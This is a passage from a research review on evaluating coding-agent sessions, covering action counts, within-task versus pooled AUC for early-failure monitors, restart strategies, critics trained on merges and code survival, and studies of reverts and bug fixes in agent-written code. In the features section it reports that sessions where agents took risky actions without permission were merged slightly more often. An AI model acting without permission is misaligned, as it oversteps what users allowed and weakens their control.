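If a score deducted one point for every action, Claude Opus 5 would score about 38 on the PyPSA task and GPT-5.6 Sol would score 85, although all ten patches passed the tests. A score that rewarded testing would favour Claude Opus 5 instead. Badertdinov and Golubev chose these cases to illustrate large differences, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

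Much of the gap in the number of actions comes from how the agents use their tools. GPT-5.6 Sol often reads hundreds of lines with one command, or changes a file with a short Python script, while Claude Opus 5 takes many small steps. An action therefore represents a different amount of work for each agent, and a limit on actions that suits one will be wrong for the other.

The effort setting can change these numbers even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions at its lowest effort setting and 54.4 at its highest. More than half of the extra actions were searches and reads, while the number of test runs barely changed. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Many reviewers would welcome the extra checking, but a score that penalizes length would drop at the higher setting.

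Agents work in ways distinctive enough to identify them. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled each of 111 agents using eight measures that excluded outcomes, tool names and the total number of actions. Using an agent's profile from one half of the repositories, a program picked out the same agent on the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The agents did not all attempt the same mix of tasks, which may have made some of them easier to recognise. But if process signals identify agents this well, a score built from them may largely reflect which agent did the work.

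The action counts are more reliable than some of the finer measures. The researchers compared their program's classifications of 500 actions with the consensus of six language models. The classifications matched on the main type of action in 82.4% of cases, but on the type of edit in only 68.8%.

### Repeated runs by one agent

Removing both confounders requires comparing successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. Tasks with both outcomes are common enough to study. In *ScienceIDE*, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts.

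*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compares successful and failed runs on the same task, using two open models that each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. For one model, it tests whether the length of a run so far predicts its outcome. At four points within the first ten turns, length ranked a successful and a failed run on the same task correctly 50.2% to 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This removes the case for stopping a run early just because its first turns are long, but it doesn't show whether a run's final length predicts its outcome. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports early within-task AUCs of about 0.50, using many more signals.

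The penalty for retries has a similar problem, at least outside coding. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs on tasks that require tools and found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded. Agents seem to retry out of habit on these tasks, so subtracting points for retries would lower the scores of successful and failed runs alike.

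Complete runs contain more information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues combined signals such as the number of turns, error messages, repetition and the variety of tools, and reached a within-task AUC of 0.656 on complete runs. A score like this could help a team choose between two attempts at the same task when no tests exist, but if only one attempt was correct, the team would still pick the faulty one about one time in three.

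## Tests of whether early behaviour predicts failure

Signals from a complete run come too late to save computation on a failed one. Several research groups have therefore built monitors, programs that score a run while the agent is still working, so that a team can stop or restart it. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, recent monitors often have reported AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Most of this apparent accuracy comes from telling hard tasks from easy ones. When the same agent runs the same task twice, the first part of the log has usually predicted the outcomes no better than chance.

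### Pooled and within-task AUC

Pooled AUC compares every successful run in a collection with every failed one, whatever tasks they come from. Within-task AUC compares only runs by the same agent on the same task. This excludes tasks the agent always solves or always fails, because they have no pair of one success and one failure to compare. A task with two successes and three failures contributes six pairs, and every pair counts equally.

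Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved task A nine times and task B once. Suppose a program scores every run by its task's solve rate, 0.9 for task A and 0.1 for task B, without using any information about what the agent did. The ten successes and ten failures across both tasks form 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

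| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Which run scores higher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | Task B | 9 × 9 = 81 | the success | 81 |
| Task A | Task A | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Task B | Task B | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Task B | Task A | 1 × 1 = 1 | the failure | 0 |

The pooled AUC is (81 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 pairs in the two middle rows, which are all ties, so it is 9 / 18 = 0.50. A team could use this score to decide which task to give to a person, but not which of two attempts at the same task to keep.

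The two measures are linked by a formula in which w is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC

In the example, w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For one model's ten runs on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, w was about 0.0007. If a monitor for those runs went from guessing to perfect ranking within every task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would rise by only 0.0007 × 0.5 = 0.00035. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that w is zero if each task has only one run. In that case, even a high pooled AUC can't show whether a monitor has learned anything about the run beyond its task.

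### A test on 147,002 runs

Srinivasan and colleagues collected 147,002 public runs from four combinations of model and scaffold: OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, and SWE-agent with Qwen3.5-122B. The agents had attempted many tasks several times, and the benchmark's tests showed which attempts succeeded.

The researchers cut each log off at fixed points between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens and tried to predict the outcome from the part before the cut. At each point, they counted only runs still in progress, since a finished run can no longer be stopped. They tested every predictor on repositories absent from its training data, so it couldn't do well by memorising projects. By the main cut, at 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had included a test command and 33% had included an edit, so the predictions were based on some substantive work.

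Outcomes depended heavily on the task. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across the four combinations, where 1 means that runs on the same task always had the same outcome and a value close to 0 means that they agreed no more than runs on different tasks. In the largest collection, which averaged about eleven runs per task, only 28% of the tasks had both a success and a failure.

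Tasks that are hard for one agent also tend to be hard for others. On 7,102 tasks that SWE-agent and OpenHands both attempted with Qwen3.5, the two agents' solve rates had a rank correlation of 0.67. *DARE* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 in task difficulty between successive generations of agents on SWE-bench. A monitor can therefore look accurate on a new agent by identifying hard tasks, even if it has learned nothing about how that agent fails.

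### Early ranking on the same task

Srinivasan and colleagues' simplest predictor used eight features of the task description, such as its length and whether it mentioned an error. They then added as many as 18 counts of the agent's behaviour, including files inspected, repeated commands, error messages and edits. Many session scores use similar signals. At 20,000 tokens in the largest collection, the additional counts raised the pooled AUC from 0.57 to 0.61, but the within-task AUC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings.

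More elaborate methods did no better. One predictor learned only from differences between successful and failed runs on the same task, so differences in task difficulty couldn't affect its results. Its within-task AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.51. Another used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) of the task description and the agent's first turn. Its AUC was 0.49 at 5,000 tokens.

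The last was a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which received the task description and the most recent messages. Across 32,406 runs, its average within-task AUC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51), and the result was similar for easy and hard tasks. Its probabilities were also too confident. Its log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes and where lower is better, was between 0.88 and 1.79 in the three parts of the test. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.69.

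Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues obtained similar results with monitors that other teams had designed. One of these, *EarlyEval* (2026), had a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect the task. After five steps, its within-task AUC was between 0.45 and 0.52. This needn't be a problem for its intended use, making repeated benchmark evaluations cheaper, because a monitor can estimate how many tasks a new version will solve even if it can't identify which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

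Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a monitor with access to the model's internal activity, which might do better. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used this activity to predict whether the code at a given moment passed the tests, with a pooled AUC of up to 0.83. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from the same collection to predict the final outcome from the first ten turns, and their average within-task AUC was 0.51 for both models. Both results may be right because the studies predicted different things, but the second study's task is closer to what an early warning has to do.

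These findings are not fully independent. The largest collection in Srinivasan and colleagues' study is also one of those that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, and Wesley Assunção is an author of both papers and of *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*. Bulut, working separately on mathematics problems, rebuilt a published method that predicts from a model's first few tokens whether its answer will be right. It had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, but an AUC of 0.496 when he compared attempts at the same problem.

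One experiment found a useful early signal when comparing runs of the same task. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a judge several unfinished runs at once. The judge wrote criteria for that task, drawing on lessons from other tasks with known outcomes, and scored all the runs against them. With eight candidates and a cut-off of 20 turns, choosing a run by these scores solved 64.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 68.6% and 64.5%. A trained critic from the OpenHands project, with the same cut-off, did no better than chance.

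Comparing runs side by side may reveal differences that a score for a single run misses. But the method also drops weak runs and starts new continuations from promising ones, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone.

### Later stages and weaker agents

The within-task signal gets stronger as a run continues. In Srinivasan and colleagues' largest collection, the AUC was 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, by which point 77% of the runs had ended. The AUC was 0.62 for a measure taken at the end of a run, the share of the sections changed in the official fix that the agent had also edited. A team can't calculate this share for a real session, but the result confirms that successful and failed runs eventually diverge.

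The near-random results therefore apply only to the early parts of runs. Complete sessions may still contain signs of failure, and critic models that choose among complete runs have had some success. The four settings also use only open-weight models on benchmark issues, with no user involved. In a real session, a user's correction can provide information that these logs lack.

Failures seem easier to predict from behaviour in weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUC of 0.60 after ten turns for three older Llama models, but the AUC stayed near 0.50, or chance level, for the stronger Qwen3-Coder. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. That benchmark had only about 60 pairs per model on average, so the individual figures are uncertain. The trend fits Graphectory's weaker results for Claude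 Sonnet 4.

### Restarting runs with low scores

Even a weak monitor might be worth using if restarting uses few tokens. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying the recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, they stopped the lowest-scoring half of the active runs and replaced each with another recorded run on the same task. The two runs together could use at most 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had up to 55,000. They compared this with stopping the same number of runs at random and with letting every run continue. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved their task.

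| Setting | Let runs continue | Restart low scores | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |

With SWE-agent, restarting low-scoring runs beat random restarts by 1.98 percentage points. The score can't rank runs on the same task, and 1.75 of those points came from which tasks had their runs stopped. Low scores went mostly to hard tasks, where stopping a run loses little because it would probably have failed anyway. Random restarts also stopped runs on easy tasks, where many would have succeeded. In two of the four settings, the monitor's choice of tasks lowered its results, and random restarts did slightly better.

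Letting runs continue worked best in all four settings. If a score doesn't separate good runs from bad ones on the same task, a replacement run has the same chance of success as the original. Restarting then wastes the first 20,000 tokens and leaves the new run fewer tokens to finish the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven thresholds and four token limits, for 224 configurations in total. In 216, continuing was better on solve rate or cost and at least as good on the other. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting had a solve rate 0.003 percentage points higher but cost slightly more. These counts make the evidence look broader than it is, because half of the configurations restart runs at random, and half have limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, where 91% to 100% of runs need more tokens than a replacement run would have left. The 56 configurations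 that restart low-scoring runs under the two higher limits are more informative, and continuing did better in at least 55 of them.

Retrying could help, because luck plays a large part in many failures. In repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty and 42% to differences between runs by the same model on the same task. But a monitor raises most of its alarms on hard tasks, where a second attempt will probably fail too. A failure on an easy task is much more likely to be bad luck that a retry could fix, but it is less likely to trigger an alarm.

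### Keeping the edits from a stopped run

A restart from scratch also discards any useful edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep them. Their monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. After an alarm, RestartSmart starts the same agent again without the old conversation and gives it the earlier edits as a patch that it can inspect, apply or ignore.

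On 100 test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% without interference. The monitor's threshold was then set to allow it to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting stopped runs with their edits kept raised the solve rate to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. Of the runs that FailFast had wrongly stopped, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, compared with 8.8% after a restart that kept the edits. Both kinds of restart followed the same alarms, so the comparison supports keeping the edits but doesn't show that the monitor chose the right runs to stop.

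FailFast saves tokens only when it stops runs without replacing them. Restarting with the edits used 43.8% more tokens than letting each run finish. With a target of 5% false alarms, stopping alone saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, including Gemini 3 Flash. The 20.4% saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, but its solve rate would fall by about three percentage points, so its tokens per solved task would fall by about 16%.

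Much of FailFast's ability to find failures doesn't depend on recent behaviour. With Qwen3.6-27B and the same 5% target, it caught 30.5% of failing runs, compared with 22.8% for a version without data on the recent steps and 19.8% for a rule that only counted steps. This matters less when the aim is to save money, because stopping a run on a hopeless task saves tokens whatever triggered the alarm. But a team that can recognise such a task in advance would save more by not starting the run.

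Advice during a run can also do harm. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives the agent feedback as it works. The feedback raised the solve rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 percentage points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect predictions of failure would raise success by at most four to eight points, because intervening also disrupts runs that would have succeeded.

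### When early stopping pays

Stopping runs early has to meet a higher standard when a team could spend the tokens on other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and simulated monitors of different quality. Early stopping solved more tasks than good task selection alone only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The real early monitors had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

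Choosing tasks well made a much larger difference. With a budget of two million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the program favoured tasks that looked easy and likely to use few tokens, compared with 53 when it took all tasks in turn. However, this method had unusually good information, because it used another model's results on the same tasks and already had the average number of tokens each task used.

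In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a more favourable case for stopping, using newer commercial models. They trained a small monitor on completed runs and tested it on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After five steps, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.65. Each agent attempted each task only once, so this result can't show whether the monitor recognised bad runs or hard tasks.

The savings varied widely between models and benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, StopLoss lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and kept 99.0% of the successful runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stopped no runs that would have failed, and the cost rose by 0.2%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it cut the cost per solved task by 24.2% for Luna, but it also stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Luna's threshold was the same on both benchmarks, and the monitor ranked runs about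 equally well on both. A fixed cut-off can therefore stop few successful runs on one set of tasks and many on another, which is a risk for any session score with fixed letter grades.

A more accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5, judging Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified, had the highest AUC in the study (0.747). Stopping the runs it flagged saved 16.0% of the agent's costs, but the judge's own calls cost 44.9% as much as running the agent on every task to the end.

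## Scores tested against merges and surviving code

Almost all the studies so far measured success with a benchmark's tests. Ordinary sessions have no hidden tests, but some leave a record of what happened to the code. Programmers often submit a change as a pull request, which the project can merge (accept) or close, and the project's history shows whether anyone later undid or repaired the change. A critic trained on such records predicts these outcomes in real projects somewhat better than guessing. But projects sometimes merge faulty code and rewrite good code, so a score that predicts these outcomes may still be poor at predicting whether code is correct.

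### Tracing code back to a request

Wang and colleagues, who trained the OpenHands critic, needed an outcome for each segment, meaning one request and the work that follows it. But one pull request can contain work from several conversations, and each conversation can contain several requests.

They therefore linked segments to commits. Their program searches the agent's tool output for the messages that appear when someone creates a commit, extracts the commit's identifier and looks for it in the pull request. If the evidence is ambiguous, the segment gets no survival label. This avoids crediting code to the wrong segment but leaves only 5,349 of the 151,837 segments with a survival figure, compared with 9,750 with a merge decision.

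A merge decision gives every segment in a pull request the same label. Code survival gives each segment its own:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change / all lines that those commits added or modified

Suppose the agent in the original invoicing session commits its work after each of the user's two messages. In the first segment, it changes one line in the report file and three in the shared helper. After the user objects, it restores the three helper lines and adds three lines to the report file. The final change contains only the four lines in the report file. Survival is 1/4, or 0.25, for the first segment and 3/6, or 0.50, for the second, because the restored helper lines match the original code and so don't appear in the final change. The agent did what the user asked in the second segment, but the formula counts half of that work as lost.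 The four surviving lines still leave out an invoice from 3 p.m. on the last day of the month.

The program matches lines by file and text, so moving a correct function to another file also lowers survival. It compares each segment with the change as merged, so the measure doesn't reflect anything that happens to the code after the merge.

### Training on 24 features

Few segments have an outcome, so most of the data would be useless for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues therefore described every segment with 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as insufficient testing or repeating the same failed action at least three times. Nine concern the user's reply, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two concern faults in the infrastructure. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 proposed patterns that seemed to distinguish good segments from bad ones, and human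 experts merged, split and redefined them. Then o3 labelled all the segments without seeing their outcomes.

The critic is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on two tasks together. It predicts the 24 features for every segment, and the outcome wherever one is known. The large majority of segments have no known outcome, but the critic still learns to recognise behaviour from them. It learns which behaviour goes with success from the segments that do have one. Wang and colleagues also added 4,238 benchmark runs to the training data.

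The trained critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. It reproduces o3's labels with an average AUC of 0.78, and up to 0.94 for repeated failed actions, but this measures agreement with another model, not with people. The critic reads only the last 64,000 tokens of a segment. More than one segment in ten is longer than that, so the critic misses the beginning, which may include the user's request.

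### Features in benchmarks and real work

Wang and colleagues checked whether each feature was meaningful by comparing the success rates of segments with and without it. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
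| Insufficient analysis | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Repeating a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| User asks to remove or undo work | – | – | −13 |
| User expresses frustration | – | – | +1 |

On the two benchmarks, sessions with the core failures have success rates about 15 to 21 points lower. In real work, most of these differences nearly disappear, and sessions with repeated failed actions succeed slightly more often. So do those with unrequested additions (+4 points) and those with risky actions taken without permission (+5 points). All three differences are statistically significant, but they don't show that repeating failed actions helps, because the comparison mixes different requests and users who sit through a long, messy session may be determined to get the change merged.

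These results weaken the case for scores that subtract points for loops and complaints. User frustration had no detectable relation to the outcome in 842 real segments, and the effect of corrections (−3) was also too small to distinguish from zero. The one large effect, for requests to undo work, is partly circular, because code that the agent deletes at the user's request can't survive.

Only segments linked to a pull request have an outcome, so the comparison, like SWE-chat, leaves out work that users discarded. This may be partly why the real effects look small.

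### Predicting merges and survival

Wang and colleagues tested the critics on real segments kept out of training. Of these, 1,547 had a merge decision and 1,083 had a survival figure.

| Training | AUC for merges | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes without the features | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes with the features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmarks predicted real outcomes no better than guessing, so a score validated on SWE-bench may not work on a team's own sessions. Part of the mismatch arises because passing tests and getting merged are different outcomes.

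The 0.69 comes from the best of three versions trained on survival with the features. That version counts a segment as a success only if every line survived. A version that requires at least half the lines to survive reached 0.54, and one that predicts the exact share of surviving lines reached 0.51. The second invoicing segment, with a survival share of 0.50, would be a failure for the first version and a success for the second. Because the result depends so much on how the researchers define success, it needs repeating on new data.

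Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training label than merging, because its score of 0.69 is higher than merging's 0.58. But the two scores measure how well the critics predict different outcomes, and one outcome may be easier to predict. Without the features, the critics trained on merges and on survival score almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.65.

AUC also doesn't measure how the critics perform when they have to give a yes-or-no answer. The merge critics approved 99% to 100% of the segments that ended in a merge, but only because they approved nearly every segment. About 75% of the segments they approved led to a merge, which is the same rate they would get by approving everything. The best survival critic was more selective. Its published figures imply that out of 100 segments, 54 survive in full, and that the critic approves about 47 of those and about 31 of the other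 46. It would therefore reject only about a third of the segments whose code didn't fully survive.

Each real request has only one attempt, so a critic could reach an AUC above 0.5 just by learning that documentation edits survive more often than new features.

### Choosing among eight complete runs

Wang and colleagues compared runs of the same task. They took eight complete runs of each SWE-bench Verified task and kept the 148 tasks on which some runs passed and others failed. Choosing a run at random solved 57.9% of these tasks, and choosing the run that the best critic scored highest solved 73.8%. Task difficulty can't explain this gain because each choice was between runs of the same task. Monitors that read only the beginning of a log mostly performed at chance in such comparisons, which suggests that the later parts contain information the beginning lacks.

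However, four of the eight runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5, so a critic could also beat a random choice by recognising the better model. The next table shows each critic's gain over a random choice in percentage points, first among four runs by one model and then among all eight.

| Critic | Four Sonnet runs | Four Opus runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and full survival | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
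| Features and at least half survival | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Features and share of lines surviving | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Survival without features | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |

The second critic is nearly useless when all the runs come from one model, but it gains 14.2 points when the models are mixed. The third is slightly better than random within each model but much worse when the models are mixed. The simplest explanation is that some critics tend to give higher scores to the stronger model's runs and others to the weaker model's.

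The third and fifth critics both picked runs that solved 45.6% of the tasks. If they almost always picked the weaker model's runs, the stronger model's success rate must be about 2 × 57.9 − 45.6 = 70.2%, since choosing at random gives the average of the two models' rates, 57.9%. The best critic's 73.8% would then be less than four points better than always using the stronger model, which requires no critic.

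The signal that remains within one model is useful in principle, because task difficulty and the choice of model can't produce it. But a gain of 3.9 points on at most 148 tasks is at most six tasks, which could be luck. SWE-RM, which picked from 32 runs by a single model, is better evidence that a critic can find the good attempts.

Wang and colleagues also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. With the best critic, this rule gained 17.7 points over a random choice and took 1.35 attempts on average. But it also gained about 13 points with the two critics that chose badly among eight runs, and those two results are hard to reconcile.

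Using the critic to select training data made little difference. A Qwen model solved 239 of 500 tasks after training on segments the critic had chosen, compared with 231 after training on random segments and 233 with no extra training. Selecting segments by real outcomes, where they existed, worked better than using the critic's predictions. The model solved 252 tasks after training on segments whose code had survived in full.

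### What a merge decision reflects

According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests, but only 43.0% of Copilot's. Most of the unmerged ones may not be agent failures. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

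In the full data set of 9,799 pull requests, 37% were rejected. If the sample is typical, the agent clearly failed in about 13% of all pull requests, and in at most 25% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure. Clear failures made up 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's, so comparing agents by their rejection rates would be unfair to Devin.

A merge is weak evidence of success because people can merge code without checking it closely. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests, and 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. In 7.7%, reviewers had added their own commits before merging, so the agent didn't write all of the merged code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. When an agent's pull request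 is merged this way, the merge may show only that the person using the agent was satisfied.

Review standards can also change while the merge rate stays much the same. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the share of pull requests that received any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews replaced some of this work. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. Even if a session score had predicted merges equally well throughout this period, the merges it predicted at the end would have followed a much lighter check.

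### Why programmers change code

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent-written code, compared with 32.5% for human code. Most of the other commits had different purposes, such as adding features. A file's size and recent activity predicted whether someone would change the agent's code in it (AUC 0.78) better than the code itself did (0.70). Developers may therefore change correct code in a frequently edited file sooner than they fix a bug in a file they rarely open.

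Rahman and colleagues used a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer. The ratio was 0.83 when each pull request had equal weight. When each line had equal weight, it was 0.91, which was not distinguishable from 1. They explain the difference with a hypothetical example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while 99 others each add ten lines that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests have.

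*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same team, tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. Code from supervised agents, mainly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would produce. Devin's code did not last as long in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent. That fell to three comparisons when the analysis allowed for one commit often changing many lines.

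Code can also survive well yet need more bug fixes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of agent lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, although agent lines had often had less time to change. Within the same project, agent and human lines didn't differ reliably in their overall rate of change. But bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human lines, a difference that a score trained on survival alone would not capture.

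The estimated rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agent code, but the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 5% to 112%. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, the result depended on how they decided which commits were bug fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels matched one author's on a sample of 100 commits with a kappa of 0.94.

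Xia and Miller also found that agent code changed more, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For every additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, this relative rate of change was about 6% higher. This fits the idea that review catches faults, but the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

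### Reverts and later fixes

A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is stronger evidence of a problem than an ordinary edit. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked whether pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 were reverted within 90 days of merging.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
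| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Human | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ reliably from the human rate, and the Codex and human pull requests come from different mixes of projects. Projects with both agent and human pull requests contributed just 9,750 agent pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the Codex ones came from other projects. The method also searches later commits to the file that the pull request changed most for revert messages. It could therefore count a revert of somebody else's change to that file against the agent, and it would miss a rewrite of the agent's code that wasn't labelled as a revert.

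Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether later fixes repaired problems that the original change had introduced. They first looked for bug-fix pull requests that touched one of the same files within 30 days, and found them after 22.9% of 4,505 agent merges. Two people labelled a sample, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the agent merges had a fix that repaired a problem from the merge. Four out of five merges flagged by the first step had no such confirmed fix, which is a good reason to distrust studies that stop there.

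Over a shared period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes among the pull requests in their data set, which includes only a sample of human ones. Missing fixes written by people would lower the rate for human merges more, since people wrote 89% of the confirmed fixes to human merges and 27% of those to agent merges. The 30-day limit also leaves out defects found later, such as most of those that Patel and colleagues collected.

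Two studies that trace bugs back to their source are more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a method called SZZ, which starts from a bug fix and finds the commit that last changed the repaired lines. In 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, agents introduced such bugs slightly less often in each of four periods, but the difference was reliable in only one. The method identified bug fixes by keywords such as "fix" and "fail", the kind of rule that Rahman and colleagues found unreliable.

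*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a cruder test on a much larger collection. It checks who made the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But the last commit before a fix may not have caused the bug. The test also ignores fixes made by agents, which are close to half of the bug fixes to agent code in Xia and Miller's data.

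He and colleagues found no increase in the share of reverts as AI use grew at the company they studied. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse, but the results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

All of these field studies compare agents with people. To validate a session score, researchers would have to compare sessions that led to later fixes with sessions that didn't. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest. They examined four signals that were visible when a pull request was merged, and overall these barely differed between agent merges that later needed a fix and those that didn't. Within the same project, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Larger or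 harder tasks may explain this, but it is a reason for caution about graders like agentsesh's and gptme's, which treat each additional commit as a sign of a better session.

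## How far the outcome checks can be trusted

Merges and later bug fixes are imperfect evidence of whether code is correct, and so are the hidden tests behind most benchmark results. Audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that up to a fifth of the patches that pass its tests are wrong, and up to a third of the patches that fail may be right. Checking a session score against these outcomes can therefore make the score look better or worse than it is.

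### What each kind of check can miss

| Check | What it can miss | Does the session log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote | anything the agent misunderstood | yes |
| Tests already in the repository | new behaviour, and old behaviour they don't cover | only the ones the agent ran |
| Hidden tests | cases their authors left out | no |
| Human review | faults that are hard to see by reading | only the user's comments during the session |
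| Defects found in use | faults that nobody triggers or reports | no |

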